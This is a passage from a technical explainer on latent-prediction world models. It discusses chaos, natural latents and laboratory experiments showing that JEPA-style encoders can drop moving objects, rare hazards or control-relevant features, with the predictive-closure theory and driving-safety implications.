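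At step 20 the measurement no longer helps. The midpoint forecast is 0.5 every time, with a typical error of 0.29, and it never flags the event. The probabilistic forecast is 1% every time, which is correct, since the event happens in one run out of 100. That is enough to decide whether to take a precaution that prevents the event. The precaution is worth taking on every run if the event would do more than 100 times as much harm as the precaution itself.

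### Useless for the trajectory, needed for the spread

For a 20-step forecast, an encoder could drop all 20 measured digits without making the forecast worse. The 1% comes from the map, which a trained model would store in its predictor's weights, rather than from the measurement. Chaos can therefore justify discarding a detail, but it doesn't justify a forecast that leaves out the range of outcomes the detail could produce.

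When that range differs between situations, the encoder must retain information that predicts it. Suppose the observation also includes a switch, which is on half the time. When the switch is off, the outcome $y$ is $x_{20}$. When it is on, a damper divides the outcome's distance from 0.5 by ten, so that $y = 0.5 + (x_{20} - 0.5)/10$ and always falls between 0.45 and 0.55. The best squared-error forecast is 0.5 in both cases, so knowing the switch's state doesn't reduce the error. But the chance that $y$ exceeds 0.99 is 1% with the switch off and zero with it on.

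The switch carries about 0.76 bits of information about the outcome, out of a possible 1. Training a model to assign probabilities to this outcome strongly rewards encoding the switch's state, while training it to minimise squared error doesn't reward this at all. Ice on a road can act like the switch by widening the range of paths a car might take while leaving its average path about the same.

A latent-prediction model might partly avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to predict $y$ itself. If one component of its representation is 1 when $y > 0.99$ and 0 otherwise, then the best squared-error forecast of that component is the probability of the event. (Under absolute error the best forecast would be 0, since the event is unlikely.) So a single averaged forecast can represent a risk if the encoder has a component for the dangerous event, but training on prediction error alone doesn't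 reward the encoder for having one.

### A coin toss at the kerb

Microscopic causes sometimes matter far away, which looks like a counterexample to this account. Suppose the child at the kerb tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. Tiny differences in the flick of a thumb then determine whether a car 30 metres away has to brake. Similarly, a change in one DNA molecule can end up in every cell of a descendant. The research group AI Impacts thinks chaos probably connects atomic to visible scales in at least some important part of the brain, in some circumstances, but acknowledges that this is hard to show.

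Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, similarly suggested to Wentworth that if chaos amplifies tiny differences, the balls are "doing an amazing job of measuring the initial state". Wentworth partly agreed, but replied that chaos measures only "some very particular things" very well. The first ten digits of a later state may depend on a hundred digits of an earlier one, but they can hold only ten digits' worth of information about them. Similarly, the coin's final state holds only one bit of information about the thumb.

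What a model should keep therefore depends on when it observes the scene. While the coin is in the air, no ordinary camera can extract the outcome from the thumb's motion, so the model loses nothing by ignoring that motion. It does need to represent that a toss is under way and that the child has an even chance of crossing. Once the coin lands, the outcome is visible on the coin, the child remembers it, and the child's movement soon reveals it to the whole street. The outcome is now relevant far away, so by Wentworth's criterion the model should keep it.

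This defence of the theory is sound, but it allows any detail to be counted as relevant after it turns out to matter. The theory gives no way to tell beforehand which small details will have large effects, and a learned encoder has to keep or drop them beforehand. The coin covers a few pixels, and in nearly every other street scene something that small makes no difference. An encoder that has learned to drop such details will probably drop the coin just when it becomes informative.

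All of this matters less when measurements are frequent. Someone who measures the doubling map to 20 binary digits every ten steps is never uncertain by more than about a thousandth. AI Impacts makes the related point that controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that arrive faster than the errors grow. A planner that takes in a new frame every few actions gets this benefit, as long as its encoder keeps the new information in the frame.

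### Natural latents

Later work replaces the endless chain of whispers with just two parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two idealised observers who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They call a hidden variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

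- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ provides any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

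Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation also determines every natural latent. Anything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must pass through the mediating variable, and redundancy means that they share $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Another observer could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as the hidden variable, so $\Lambda$ must be recoverable from each one.

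For a world model, $X_1$ can be the present and $X_2$ the future. A representation that captures everything connecting the two must contain every natural latent between them. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets scrambled. The unchanged part is approximately a natural latent between the starting and ending states.

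The switch in the doubling-map example isn't a natural latent. It satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because an outcome of 0.5 doesn't reveal whether the switch was on. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a loaded die, one roll reveals little about the die's bias, but the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. This suggests that a factor that only changes the odds becomes a natural latent when each part of the data contains enough outcomes to reveal it. That could take millions of frames for a hazard that appears in 1 frame in 100,000, but ice that remains visible in later frames would require far fewer.

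### Limited capacity and rare cases

These proofs assume ideal observers that agree on the probabilities of everything in $X_1$ and $X_2$. A network trained on finite data is most likely to get the probabilities of rare events wrong, so the assumption is weakest for hazards.

The proofs also place no limit on the observers' capacity. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. The guarantee no longer applies if a model compresses so far that its representation fails to satisfy mediation.

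The Telephone Theorem also allows the surviving summary to be large, since a chain that passes on every detail satisfies it. In slides published by the Topos Institute, Wentworth presents it as an empirical observation that useful summaries are small. Even a summary that is tiny compared with a street might need more than the 192 numbers that LeWorldModel keeps. *Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis more directly, arguing that the usefulness of an abstraction depends on a system's goals. That objection has some force for a network trained only to forecast video, which has no such goals.

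The theorems allow for approximation, but the error they allow can be large compared with the information a rare hazard contributes. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, the allowed error is about 0.12 bits. That is more than 600 times the most that the rare hazard in the bottleneck example can contribute per frame. A representation could therefore lose the hazard completely and stay within the allowed error, though that error would be different for camera frames.

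*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial solution. If 99.999% of a dataset's frames are ordinary and 0.001% show hazards, a variable can look like a natural latent over the whole mixture merely because the ordinary frames dominate. The theorem shows that if the variable remains an approximate natural latent when the proportions change, it is also one for each kind of frame separately. A developer could apply the same idea to a world model by raising the share of hazard frames to, say, one half and checking whether the representation still captures what connects present and future. But the developer would first have to find the hazard frames, and can do so only for hazards that somebody has already thought of.

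## Laboratory tests of models that predict their own representations

Researchers choose every variable in a laboratory scene, so they can probe for each one and find out which ones the encoder dropped. They can't check a model of a real street this completely, because nobody can list everything it should represent. These tests target one of the four faults that could stop a car from slowing for the child at the kerb: the encoder didn't represent a feature that was in the training data.

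### A moving dot over fixed noise

Most of this work builds on an experiment in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal, LeCun and colleagues, 2022). Each video showed a blurred dot moving around a square in 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The model received the first frame and 16 actions, each specifying the dot's next displacement. The predictor computed the representation at each later step, and the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the dot's position from the results.

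The researchers overlaid noise on the films, made of either random pixels or small photographs. The noise changed either in every frame or only between films. They trained two latent-prediction models on a million films. One prevented collapse with VICReg, the variance-and-correlation penalty described earlier, and the other used SimCLR, a contrastive method. They also trained a pixel-prediction model and tried 100 settings of each model for every type and level of noise.

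When the noise kept changing, all the models located the dot well. The latent-prediction models handled brighter noise without retuning, while the pixel-prediction model did much worse unless it was retuned. When the noise was fixed, both latent-prediction models failed, but the pixel-prediction model still located the dot in noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

A variant without noise had three dots. The actions moved one dot, another wandered at random, and the third stayed still within each film but changed position between films. The table gives the probe's typical error as a fraction of the square's side.

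| Model | Dot that the actions move | Dot that moves at random | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Latent prediction with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Latent prediction with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

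Even the model trained on the true positions had an error of 0.18 for the random dot, because the first frame shows only where that dot starts. The VICReg model retained the position of the stationary dot but not those of the other two. Its error for the dot that the actions move was larger than an untrained network's, so training had removed information about that dot.

Sobal and colleagues say the SimCLR model failed in the same way, but its results fit a different failure. Its error of 0.193 for both moving dots is close to the lowest achievable from the first frame alone. The encoder may have recorded where both dots started, and the predictor may have failed to use the actions.

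The researchers concluded that these models favour slow features, meaning properties that change little from one time step to the next. They conjectured that a model trained on dash-cam videos might learn cloud patterns, which are easy to predict, rather than the behaviour of other road users. They didn't test this on driving videos.

### Why a fixed background satisfies the loss

Suppose the encoder copies some of the background pixels and nothing else. These pixels never change within a film, so $z_{t+1} = z_t$. If the predictor returns its input unchanged, the prediction error $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$ is zero. The pixels vary at random between films, so the representations are well spread and uncorrelated, and VICReg adds no penalty. The total loss is therefore zero, although the representation contains no information about the dot.

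A check for collapse would find nothing wrong, because different films get very different representations.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) proved in *H-JEPA* that the problem extends to every regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of single representations, including LeWorldModel's SIGReg. The proof assumes that the background stays constant within each film, varies enough between films and can be read from one frame. The encoder converts the background into a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then reshapes that number into whatever distribution the regulariser favours, such as a bell curve. The predictor again returns its input, so both the prediction error and the penalty reach their minimum. Ruling out this solution requires a term that compares representations from different moments, because the penalty stays at its minimum however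 much weight the regulariser is given.

The conditions help explain why the fault appears in some experiments and not in others. If every film has the same background, an encoder that records only the background produces the same representation for every film, and the regulariser penalises it. Footage of a robot from a fixed camera in one room comes close to this. Driving footage is at the other extreme, because every street looks different.

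The proof shows that an encoder can lose everything that moves and still get a perfect score, but not that training will produce such an encoder. Zhang and colleagues also show that a representation can reach zero prediction error whenever its next value follows exactly from its present value and the action. The dot that the actions moved in the three-dot films meets this condition. An encoder that kept it could in principle have reached the same loss as one that kept the stationary dot, so unpredictability can't explain why the VICReg model lost it. Something about the training process favours the slower feature, probably because copying a value is easier to learn than working out how an action changes it.

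### Pong, Dino and Golf

A better regulariser or more careful tuning might still solve the problem in practice. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MotionJEPA* with three simple games. In Pong, the agent moves two bats to hit a ball, and a scoreboard counts the goals. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus as clouds drift past. Hearts show the remaining lives, and the sky has a fixed colour. In Golf, the player steers a ball past sliding bars and a rotating cross on a wooden surface.

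Six to eight variables, not counting velocities, describe everything in each game, and the representation had 192 numbers, so a lack of space can't explain why a model left something out. The researchers trained each model on 10 million four-frame episodes. They used a six-layer network as the probe, so it could find information that a linear probe would miss.

The probe's score was its squared error divided by the variance of the feature. A score of 0 means that the probe recovered the feature exactly, and 1 means that it did no better than always guessing the feature's average. The table shows some of the results.

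| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel, default | LeWorldModel, tuned | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.006 |
| Dino: sky colour | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
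| Golf: sliding bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.095 |
| Golf: wood background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.033 |

With its default settings, LeWorldModel encoded the score in Pong almost perfectly but retained no information about the ball. In Dino, it encoded the colour of the sky but lost most of the information about the cactus, the only hazard in the game.

The paper's opening illustration describes LeWorldModel as retaining the score and the bats but losing the ball. This is true only of the tuned model, since the default model lost the bats too. In the tuned model, the error is 0.018 for the bats and above the paper's success threshold of 0.1 for the ball.

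Tuning meant trying different weights for the regulariser. In Pong, the best weight was about a thousand times the default and recovered most of the information about the ball. In Dino, the best weight helped with the clouds and slightly with the dinosaur, but the cactus's error rose from 0.769 to 0.990. In Golf, tuning did not help with the sliding bars. The researchers picked the best weight by probing for the objects' true positions, and a developer who hadn't thought of the cactus could not have included it in that check.

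In Dino, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000, but the training loss curve showed no sign of the change.

Karmann and colleagues also tried applying SIGReg across the frames of a film instead of across films, which penalises a representation that stays constant. This made the model favour fast features instead of slow ones. After tuning, it recovered the cactus in Dino (0.005) but lost the colour of the sky (1.004) and nearly all the information about the hearts (0.971). It recovered nothing in Golf.

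Their own method, MotionJEPA, keeps the regulariser and adds a task. A second encoder compresses the difference between two consecutive frames, and the model has to predict this compressed difference from its representations of the frames. A still background cancels out of the difference, so the main encoder has to record what moved. Sobal and colleagues had suggested using such differences as a model's input, but warned that this would discard useful background. MotionJEPA avoids this problem because its main encoder still receives the full frame.

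With the same settings in all three games, MotionJEPA encoded every feature with an error below 0.1. Its forecasts five steps ahead were less complete, with errors of 0.243 for the cactus, 0.262 for the sliding bars and 0.348 for the rotating cross. The encoder had captured these obstacles, but the predictor lost some of the information about them.

The omissions also affected planning. The researchers replaced the plain backgrounds of four simulated control tasks with a wood texture that stayed fixed during each attempt. LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of attempts on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, measured 91.2% for LeWorldModel in a similar test with the usual plain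 background. The two tests are not identical, but the background texture seems to account for most of the gap.

### Physical representation laziness

Zhu and colleagues use the term "physical representation laziness" for a representation that varies as widely as the regulariser requires but omits physical facts that the planner needs. In their main example, a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it, and a white ball bounces off the walls by itself. The agent must bring the red ball to within one pixel of a target without hitting the white one.

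LeWorldModel tracked the white ball but not the red one, and its plans succeeded 1.1% of the time. When the researchers also trained the encoder to represent the positions of both balls, the success rate rose to 92.4%. With six white balls, the same change raised the success rate from 1.9% to 67.2%.

Here the model kept the hazard and dropped the object the agent controlled. A planner needs both, because it can't avoid a collision without knowing where its own ball is. The result also suggests that it isn't safe to assume the dropped feature will always be part of the background or always be the hazard. A model could forecast the white ball's path without using the actions, even though the ball was not slow.

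This diagnosis relies on a weaker measure than a probe. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of frames and checked whether the representations were farther apart when the ball's positions were farther apart. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. But LeWorldModel also had correlations close to zero in two robot tasks where its plans succeeded 85% and 66% of the time, so a representation can evidently contain a position without its overall distances reflecting it. The improvement in planning is stronger evidence that information about the red ball was missing or unusable.

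### A random bit that decides the reward

In the experiments so far, a slow or self-moving feature displaced another feature that a good model could also have predicted. Pendharkar tested a feature that no model can predict, a random bit that the agent's action must match to earn a reward. The bit is easy to see because it sets the brightness of a 3-by-3 patch in the corner of a 12-by-12 frame. Behind the patch are four wave patterns that shift by a fixed amount at each step.

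Pendharkar gave every model the same encoder and changed only the training objective. When the model predicted its own representations, the probe's accuracy was 0.51, close to chance. Giving the predictor the agent's action as input raised it only to 0.52. The estimated mutual information was 0.00 nats in both cases, out of a possible 0.69. The representations had an effective rank of about 40, so they hadn't collapsed. When the model was trained to reconstruct the frame instead, the probe's accuracy was 1.00.

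In a second environment, Pendharkar varied how often the bit changed while keeping its effect on the reward the same. When the bit never changed within a film, the latent-prediction model kept it perfectly. When the bit was random, accuracy fell to 0.61 on average and varied a lot between runs. The difference was therefore due to how predictable the bit was.

Predictability doesn't explain all of Pendharkar's results. In another condition, the agent's action determined how the bit changed, so a predictor given the action could have forecast the bit exactly, but the probe read it with an accuracy of only 0.51. The VICReg model in the three-dot films also lost a feature that it could have predicted from the actions. In both experiments, training seems to have favoured a large or steady pattern over a small detail that the model could predict only by using the action.

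To test a remedy, Pendharkar trained the model to predict the reward as well. The model then kept the bit only when it affected the reward, whereas reconstruction kept it either way.

Only some of the training steps needed a reward label. With labels on 1% of the 20,000 steps, the probe's accuracy was 0.72. Labels on 2% (400 steps) produced a partial recovery to 0.77, just above the 0.75 threshold Pendharkar had set for success, and labels on 5% (1,000 steps) produced a full recovery to 1.00.

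A few labels are enough here only because the bit affects the reward at every step, which makes every label informative. A mattress that appears in 1 frame in 100,000 is a much harder case. If a developer labelled 5% of frames at random, only 1 frame in 2 million would both show the mattress and have a label.

### Inverse dynamics and what the agent can't move

Another remedy uses the agent's actions in place of rewards. It is inverse dynamics, the inverse objective that Rakelly and colleagues analysed. If $I$ is the network that guesses the action from the representations before and after it, the extra penalty is

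$$\|I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2.$$

A fixed background contains no information about the action, so an encoder that records only the background scores poorly. The term also compares two moments, and Zhang and colleagues proved that only penalties that do this can rule out that solution.

But the term doesn't train the encoder to record what the action doesn't affect, which is the weakness Rakelly and colleagues found with the falling fruit. In the three-dot films, the inverse-dynamics model's error in locating the dot that the actions moved was 0.035. Its error was 0.272 for the stationary dot and 0.298 for the random one, hardly better than guessing the centre.

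Karmann and colleagues' tests on games show why relying on inverse dynamics to prevent collapse is dangerous. In Golf, the model's error was 0.002 for the player's ball, 1.000 for the sliding bars and 0.986 for the rotating cross. It encoded the ball's position precisely but almost nothing about the obstacles the ball could hit. In Pong, it kept the bats but lost the ball. In Dino, it kept the dinosaur (0.028) but only part of the information about the cactus (0.434). Training a car's model this way would push it to represent the car's speed and position in the lane, because steering and braking change them, but would do little to make it represent a child at the kerb.

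One of Pendharkar's results looks more encouraging. Inverse dynamics lost the bit when the agent acted at random (accuracy 0.52) but kept it when the agent usually took the correct action (accuracy 1.00). The correct action depended on the bit, so keeping the bit helped the model guess the action. Human drivers similarly brake when a child steps into the road, which suggests that recordings of their driving could teach a model to notice children.

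The result may not carry over to driving. In Pendharkar's frames, the action had no visible effect, so the bit was the only clue to it. In a driving video, the encoder can tell that the driver braked from the car's loss of speed alone, so it doesn't need to record why the driver braked.

Combining objectives captures more of the scene than using inverse dynamics alone. In the control tasks with wooden backgrounds, the average success rate was 77.2% with inverse dynamics, 81.8% with MotionJEPA, and 86.4% with both. None of those tasks tested whether the agent could avoid something that moved independently.

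### When ignoring detail helps

The bias towards predictable features is also the main advantage of latent prediction. *VJEPA* describes a test in which this bias helps. Each observation has 20 numbers, which mix a four-number signal, a four-number distractor and a little sensor noise. The representation holds only four numbers, so a model can't keep both the signal and the distractor. At its highest setting, the distractor has about 1.7 times the signal's power.

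The table gives the share of the signal's variation that a linear probe recovered on new data.

| Model | No distractor | Strongest distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reconstructs the present observation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model that predicts the next observation | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| VJEPA, which predicts a probability distribution | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The models that had to reproduce the observation used much of their limited capacity to represent the distractor, because it caused most of the variation, while the latent-prediction models mostly ignored it. These results come from a single run. In other runs, the JEPA sometimes recovered less than half of the signal's variation at intermediate noise levels.

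The distractor in this test is only partly unpredictable. At each step it keeps 90% of its previous value and gains some random noise. The signal follows a steady rotation with much less noise, so it is easier to predict. The experimenter had chosen the signal as the component worth keeping, which happened to match the JEPA's bias toward predictable components. If the two components had swapped roles, the same bias would have led the JEPA to discard the one that mattered.

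The test also qualifies Pendharkar's result for reconstruction. Pendharkar's standard representation had 128 numbers for a 144-pixel frame, which left plenty of room for a small patch. With only four numbers, reconstruction lost much of the signal. Reproducing the whole picture therefore preserves a small detail only if the model has enough capacity for the larger ones too.

### From toy scenes to robot video

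Experiments with dots and simple games can establish that a training objective produces an omission, because the researcher knows what each frame contains, can supply unlimited data and can rule out a lack of capacity. But the researcher also decides how strongly the background competes with the important detail, so the results don't indicate how often natural video creates the same conflict. Pendharkar makes this point and leaves open whether large pretrained models such as V-JEPA 2 have the fault. Features in natural scenes are also related to one another, unlike a random bit, so an encoder may keep one feature because it helps to predict another.

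The best evidence from real video comes from Zhang and colleagues. They trained models on DROID, a collection of recordings of people remotely operating robot arms. Their copy contained 74,530 episodes, with different rooms, lighting and objects. Without an inverse-dynamics term, the encoder represented the scene but not the arm. Only about 1% of the variation in its representations came from changes within an episode, and the rest came from differences between episodes. Replacing an episode's actions with those from another episode changed the forecasts by less than 5%. This happened in all 15 runs, across five strengths of SIGReg.

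The researchers scored plans by how closely the arm's path matched a human expert's. A score of 100% means the paths are the same, 0% is the score for not moving, and a negative score is worse than that. With the strongest SIGReg setting tested, the final score was −81%. Adding inverse dynamics raised it to 31%. The researchers calculated these scores from 16 recorded clips and didn't run the plans on a robot. Still, the experiment shows that the slow-feature bias can severely harm planning on real video with real backgrounds.

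The robot experiment doesn't show what happens to people or objects that move independently of the robot. A simulated experiment in the same paper comes closer. An agent moves through four rooms alongside another object, which moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. Zhang and colleagues trained a stack of four models, each of which predicted twice as far ahead as the one below it. The agent's position stayed easy to recover at every level. The other object's position became harder to recover at higher levels, because a longer forecast is more likely to include a jump.

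Dropping the other object was useful in that task because the object didn't affect the agent's goal. But pedestrians resemble that object in that their movements are fairly predictable over half a second and much less so over five. If a car used a similar stack of models, the training pressure to represent pedestrians would be weakest at the level that planned furthest ahead.

The bias doesn't always make planning worse. Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026), in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, reproduced the fixed-noise failure in LeWorldModel. They also took trained models of a simulated robot arm and compared each predicted outcome with the goal using only the 42 slowest directions of the representation. This raised the success rate from 15.8% to 21.6% when the planner searched for its own actions. When a separate system proposed eight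 actions and the world model chose among them, the success rate was 76.7%, compared with 69.5% without the world model. Choosing with the full representation was only 1.3 percentage points better than not using the world model.

The arm moves all the time, while a cube or a drawer moves only when the arm moves it, so the slow directions described the objects that the robot was supposed to rearrange. The full representation put too much weight on copying the arm's final pose. A parked lorry, a closed lane and a sheet of ice on a road are also slow features, and a driver needs to know about all of them.

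## When an unpredictable signal is kept because it predicts something else

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that training can keep a signal the model can't forecast if that signal helps it forecast something else. For example, a traffic light's next colour may be random, but the light affects what cyclists and drivers do next, so a model without the light forecasts their movements worse. The random bit in Pendharkar's frames, by contrast, affected only the reward. The laboratory results seem to support a simpler rule, that a latent-prediction model keeps what it can forecast and drops what it can't, and under that rule it would drop the light. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives a milder version, that a representation may preserve features that are easy to predict while losing information that planning needs.

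### Theories that judge each feature by itself

Older theories score each feature by how well its present value predicts its own next value. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) works this out exactly for deep linear networks, in which every layer is a matrix multiplication. In this theory, a feature has a variance $\sigma^2$, a covariance $\lambda$ between its present and next values, and a regression coefficient $\rho = \lambda/\sigma^2$, the slope of the best straight-line forecast. The coefficient is 1 for a feature that stays constant through each film and close to 0 for one that changes at random.

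After training, an encoder with $L$ layers gives the feature a weight of $\rho^L$ if the network predicts representations, and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ if it reconstructs the target itself. With five layers, latent prediction gives a weight of 0.59 to a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ and only 0.03 to one with $\rho = 0.5$, while reconstruction gives them 0.92 and 0.56. Reconstruction learns features in order of $\lambda$, so it can learn a noisy feature early if the covariance is large. In latent prediction, the order also depends on $\rho$, which completely reversed it in one simulation. If training stops early, the two methods can therefore end up with different features.

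This calculation assumes that a feature's present value is unrelated to any other feature's next value. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to differ significantly from their assumptions about how features relate, and had not tried to extend the theory to nonlinear networks.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents an earlier linear theory, which treats training as a search for the patterns that carry over most strongly from one step to the next. Its main result requires every transition to be as likely as its reverse. A cyclist who obeys a traffic light breaks this condition. A green light and a stopped cyclist can turn into a green light and a riding cyclist, but the reverse never happens, because the cyclist keeps riding while the light is green.

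Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, in a broad class of worlds whose hidden variables change by a stable rule plus random noise, LeJEPA recovers those variables in a form that a linear probe can read. They also prove that this guarantee holds only when the variables follow a bell curve, so it doesn't cover a light that is either red or green.

### From single features to sets

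Levy and colleagues assume that an observation contains more information than the representation can hold, so the encoder must leave some out. They ask which set of features training favours. Let $S$ be a set of features, such as the light's colour and whether the cyclist is riding, and let $Y_t(S)$ be their joint values at time $t$.

The regulariser pushes the representation towards a fixed distribution $P$, whose entropy $H(P)$ limits how much information the representation can store. Levy and colleagues call a set feasible if an encoder can represent it and its entropy equals $H(P)$.

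The next step links prediction error to mutual information. Suppose that the representation has $k$ numbers and that the error in each follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma$ (the paper's symbol, here without a square). Then

$$I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the numerical precision. Since $H(P)$, $k$ and $c$ are the same for every encoder, lowering the error and raising the mutual information between successive representations are the same thing. In a three-number representation, halving $\sigma$ adds 1.5 bits.

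Finally, the representation and the full set of features that can be read from it determine each other, so they carry the same information. An ideally trained encoder therefore represents the set

$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

The quantity on the right is the set's predictive information. Levy and colleagues call the selected set the predictive closure because it comes as close as the budget allows to being closed under prediction, meaning that the present values of its features determine their next values.

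The assumption that prediction errors follow a bell curve looks doubtful for the case that motivates the theory. If the next frame depends on a coin flip, the next representation will tend to fall into one of two clusters, and the distribution of errors will have two peaks. Without the assumption, the proof shows only that training raises a lower bound on the predictive information. The theory also describes an encoder that has reached the minimum of its loss, and does not address whether training gets there.

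### One light and one cyclist

Subtracting two kinds of loss from the budget gives the same predictive information:

$$\text{predictive information} = H(P) - \text{aleatoric uncertainty} - \text{predictive leakage}.$$

The aleatoric uncertainty is $H(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_t)$, where $X_t$ is the whole present observation. Levy and colleagues call $I(X_t; Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_t(S))$ predictive leakage. It measures how much predictive information is lost by forecasting the set from its own present values alone instead of from the full observation.

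Suppose a light is red or green with equal probability at every step, independently of its past. A cyclist who obeys it rides at the next step if the light is green now and stops if it is red. The table shows the calculation in bits, first for a cyclist who always obeys and then for one who obeys 90% of the time. The last column is the entropy minus the two losses.

| Features kept | Entropy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
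|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist only, always obeys | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist, always obeys | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist only, obeys 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist, obeys 90% | 2 | 1.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

The light's present colour gives no information about its next colour, which is a coin flip. The cyclist's present movement also gives no information about the next movement, because it reflects the previous colour. Together, the light and the cyclist give 1 bit, because the light's present colour predicts the cyclist's next movement. A method that ranked features by their individual scores would put both at the bottom.

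When features evolve independently, ranking them is enough (at least if they all take up the same amount of space), and the set-level theory gives the same answer as the older theories. The answers differ only when one feature helps to predict another.

However, an encoder with limited capacity may still drop the light and the obedient cyclist. The cloud pattern in the earlier example took 1 bit to store and carried 0.92 bits about its own future. Two independent patterns of that kind would take the same 2 bits to store as the light and the cyclist and carry 1.84 bits about their future, so an encoder with a 2-bit capacity would keep the clouds. The theory shows that training can keep an unpredictable light, but whether it does depends on what else is in the picture and how much capacity the encoder has.

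A real traffic light seldom changes between frames, so it would count as a slow feature, and an encoder might keep it even if it predicted nothing else. It becomes about as unpredictable as a coin flip only when the model predicts in steps of many seconds. Levy and colleagues note that, for this reason, an encoder can keep a feature at one step length and omit it at another.

The formula also explains the earlier findings on the Pong score, which seldom changes, and the one-bit cue, which predicts nothing else in the frame. It also explains a result that Levy and colleagues cite from a group called the Enigma Team. A small pattern added to the observations took over most of the representation if it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it if it changed at every step. Every detail of a fixed pattern, however fine, is perfectly predictable, so the pattern can take up any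 amount of capacity. That may also be why widening the representation helped so little with Pendharkar's missing bit.

### The collage experiments

To test the theory, Levy and colleagues built short films from collages of small photographs, which let them change one predictive relationship and leave the rest alone. They trained latent-prediction models with SIGReg to compress each frame into three numbers, so that the features had to compete. They then trained probes on collages of photographs that the encoder had never seen. Except where noted, they trained each model three times.

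In the traffic-light test, each frame held two photographs, A and B, and a patch of 4 by 4 pixels that served as the light. At every step the film replaced one photograph with a new one. With probability $q$ the light's colour determined which photograph was replaced, green for A and red for B, and otherwise the choice was random. The light took a new random colour in every frame. At every value of $q$, each photograph had an even chance of surviving to the next frame and the light's next colour was equally likely to be green or red, so changing $q$ changed only how well the light predicted the replacement.

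At $q = 0$ the light carries no information about which photograph will go. At $q = 0.5$ it indicates the right one 75% of the time, which amounts to about 0.19 bits, and at $q = 1$ it carries a full bit. As $q$ rose, the probe read the light's colour more accurately. Stronger regularisation weakened the effect but didn't remove it. So a latent-prediction model doesn't always discard what it can't predict, even when the unpredictable patch covers only 0.4% of the frame. The linear theories can't explain this result, because the light selects which photograph persists, and no linear predictor can express that.

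The models' forecasts were far from perfect. With the light fully in control, they were 77% accurate at distinguishing the true next frame from one that could not have followed, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How one group of features displaces another

The next experiment had four photographs in two pairs. Within a pair, the film could copy a photograph into its partner's position in the next frame. The two pairs did not affect each other. In the A/B pair, the film always copied B to A's position and copied A to B's position 60% of the time. In the C/D pair, it copied D to C's position 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often it copied C to D's position, from 60% to 100%.

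As that one probability increased, the representation shifted from A and B towards C and D, although nothing about A and B had changed. The better-represented pair switched in all three runs at each of the three regulariser weights tested, so this is one of the paper's firmer results.

This finding is a problem for safety because a developer who has checked that a model represents pedestrians can't assume it will still do so after retraining on richer input. Levy and colleagues give the example of adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process, which could make the model drop features of the original observations. They didn't test this example, but the four-photograph experiment has the same structure.

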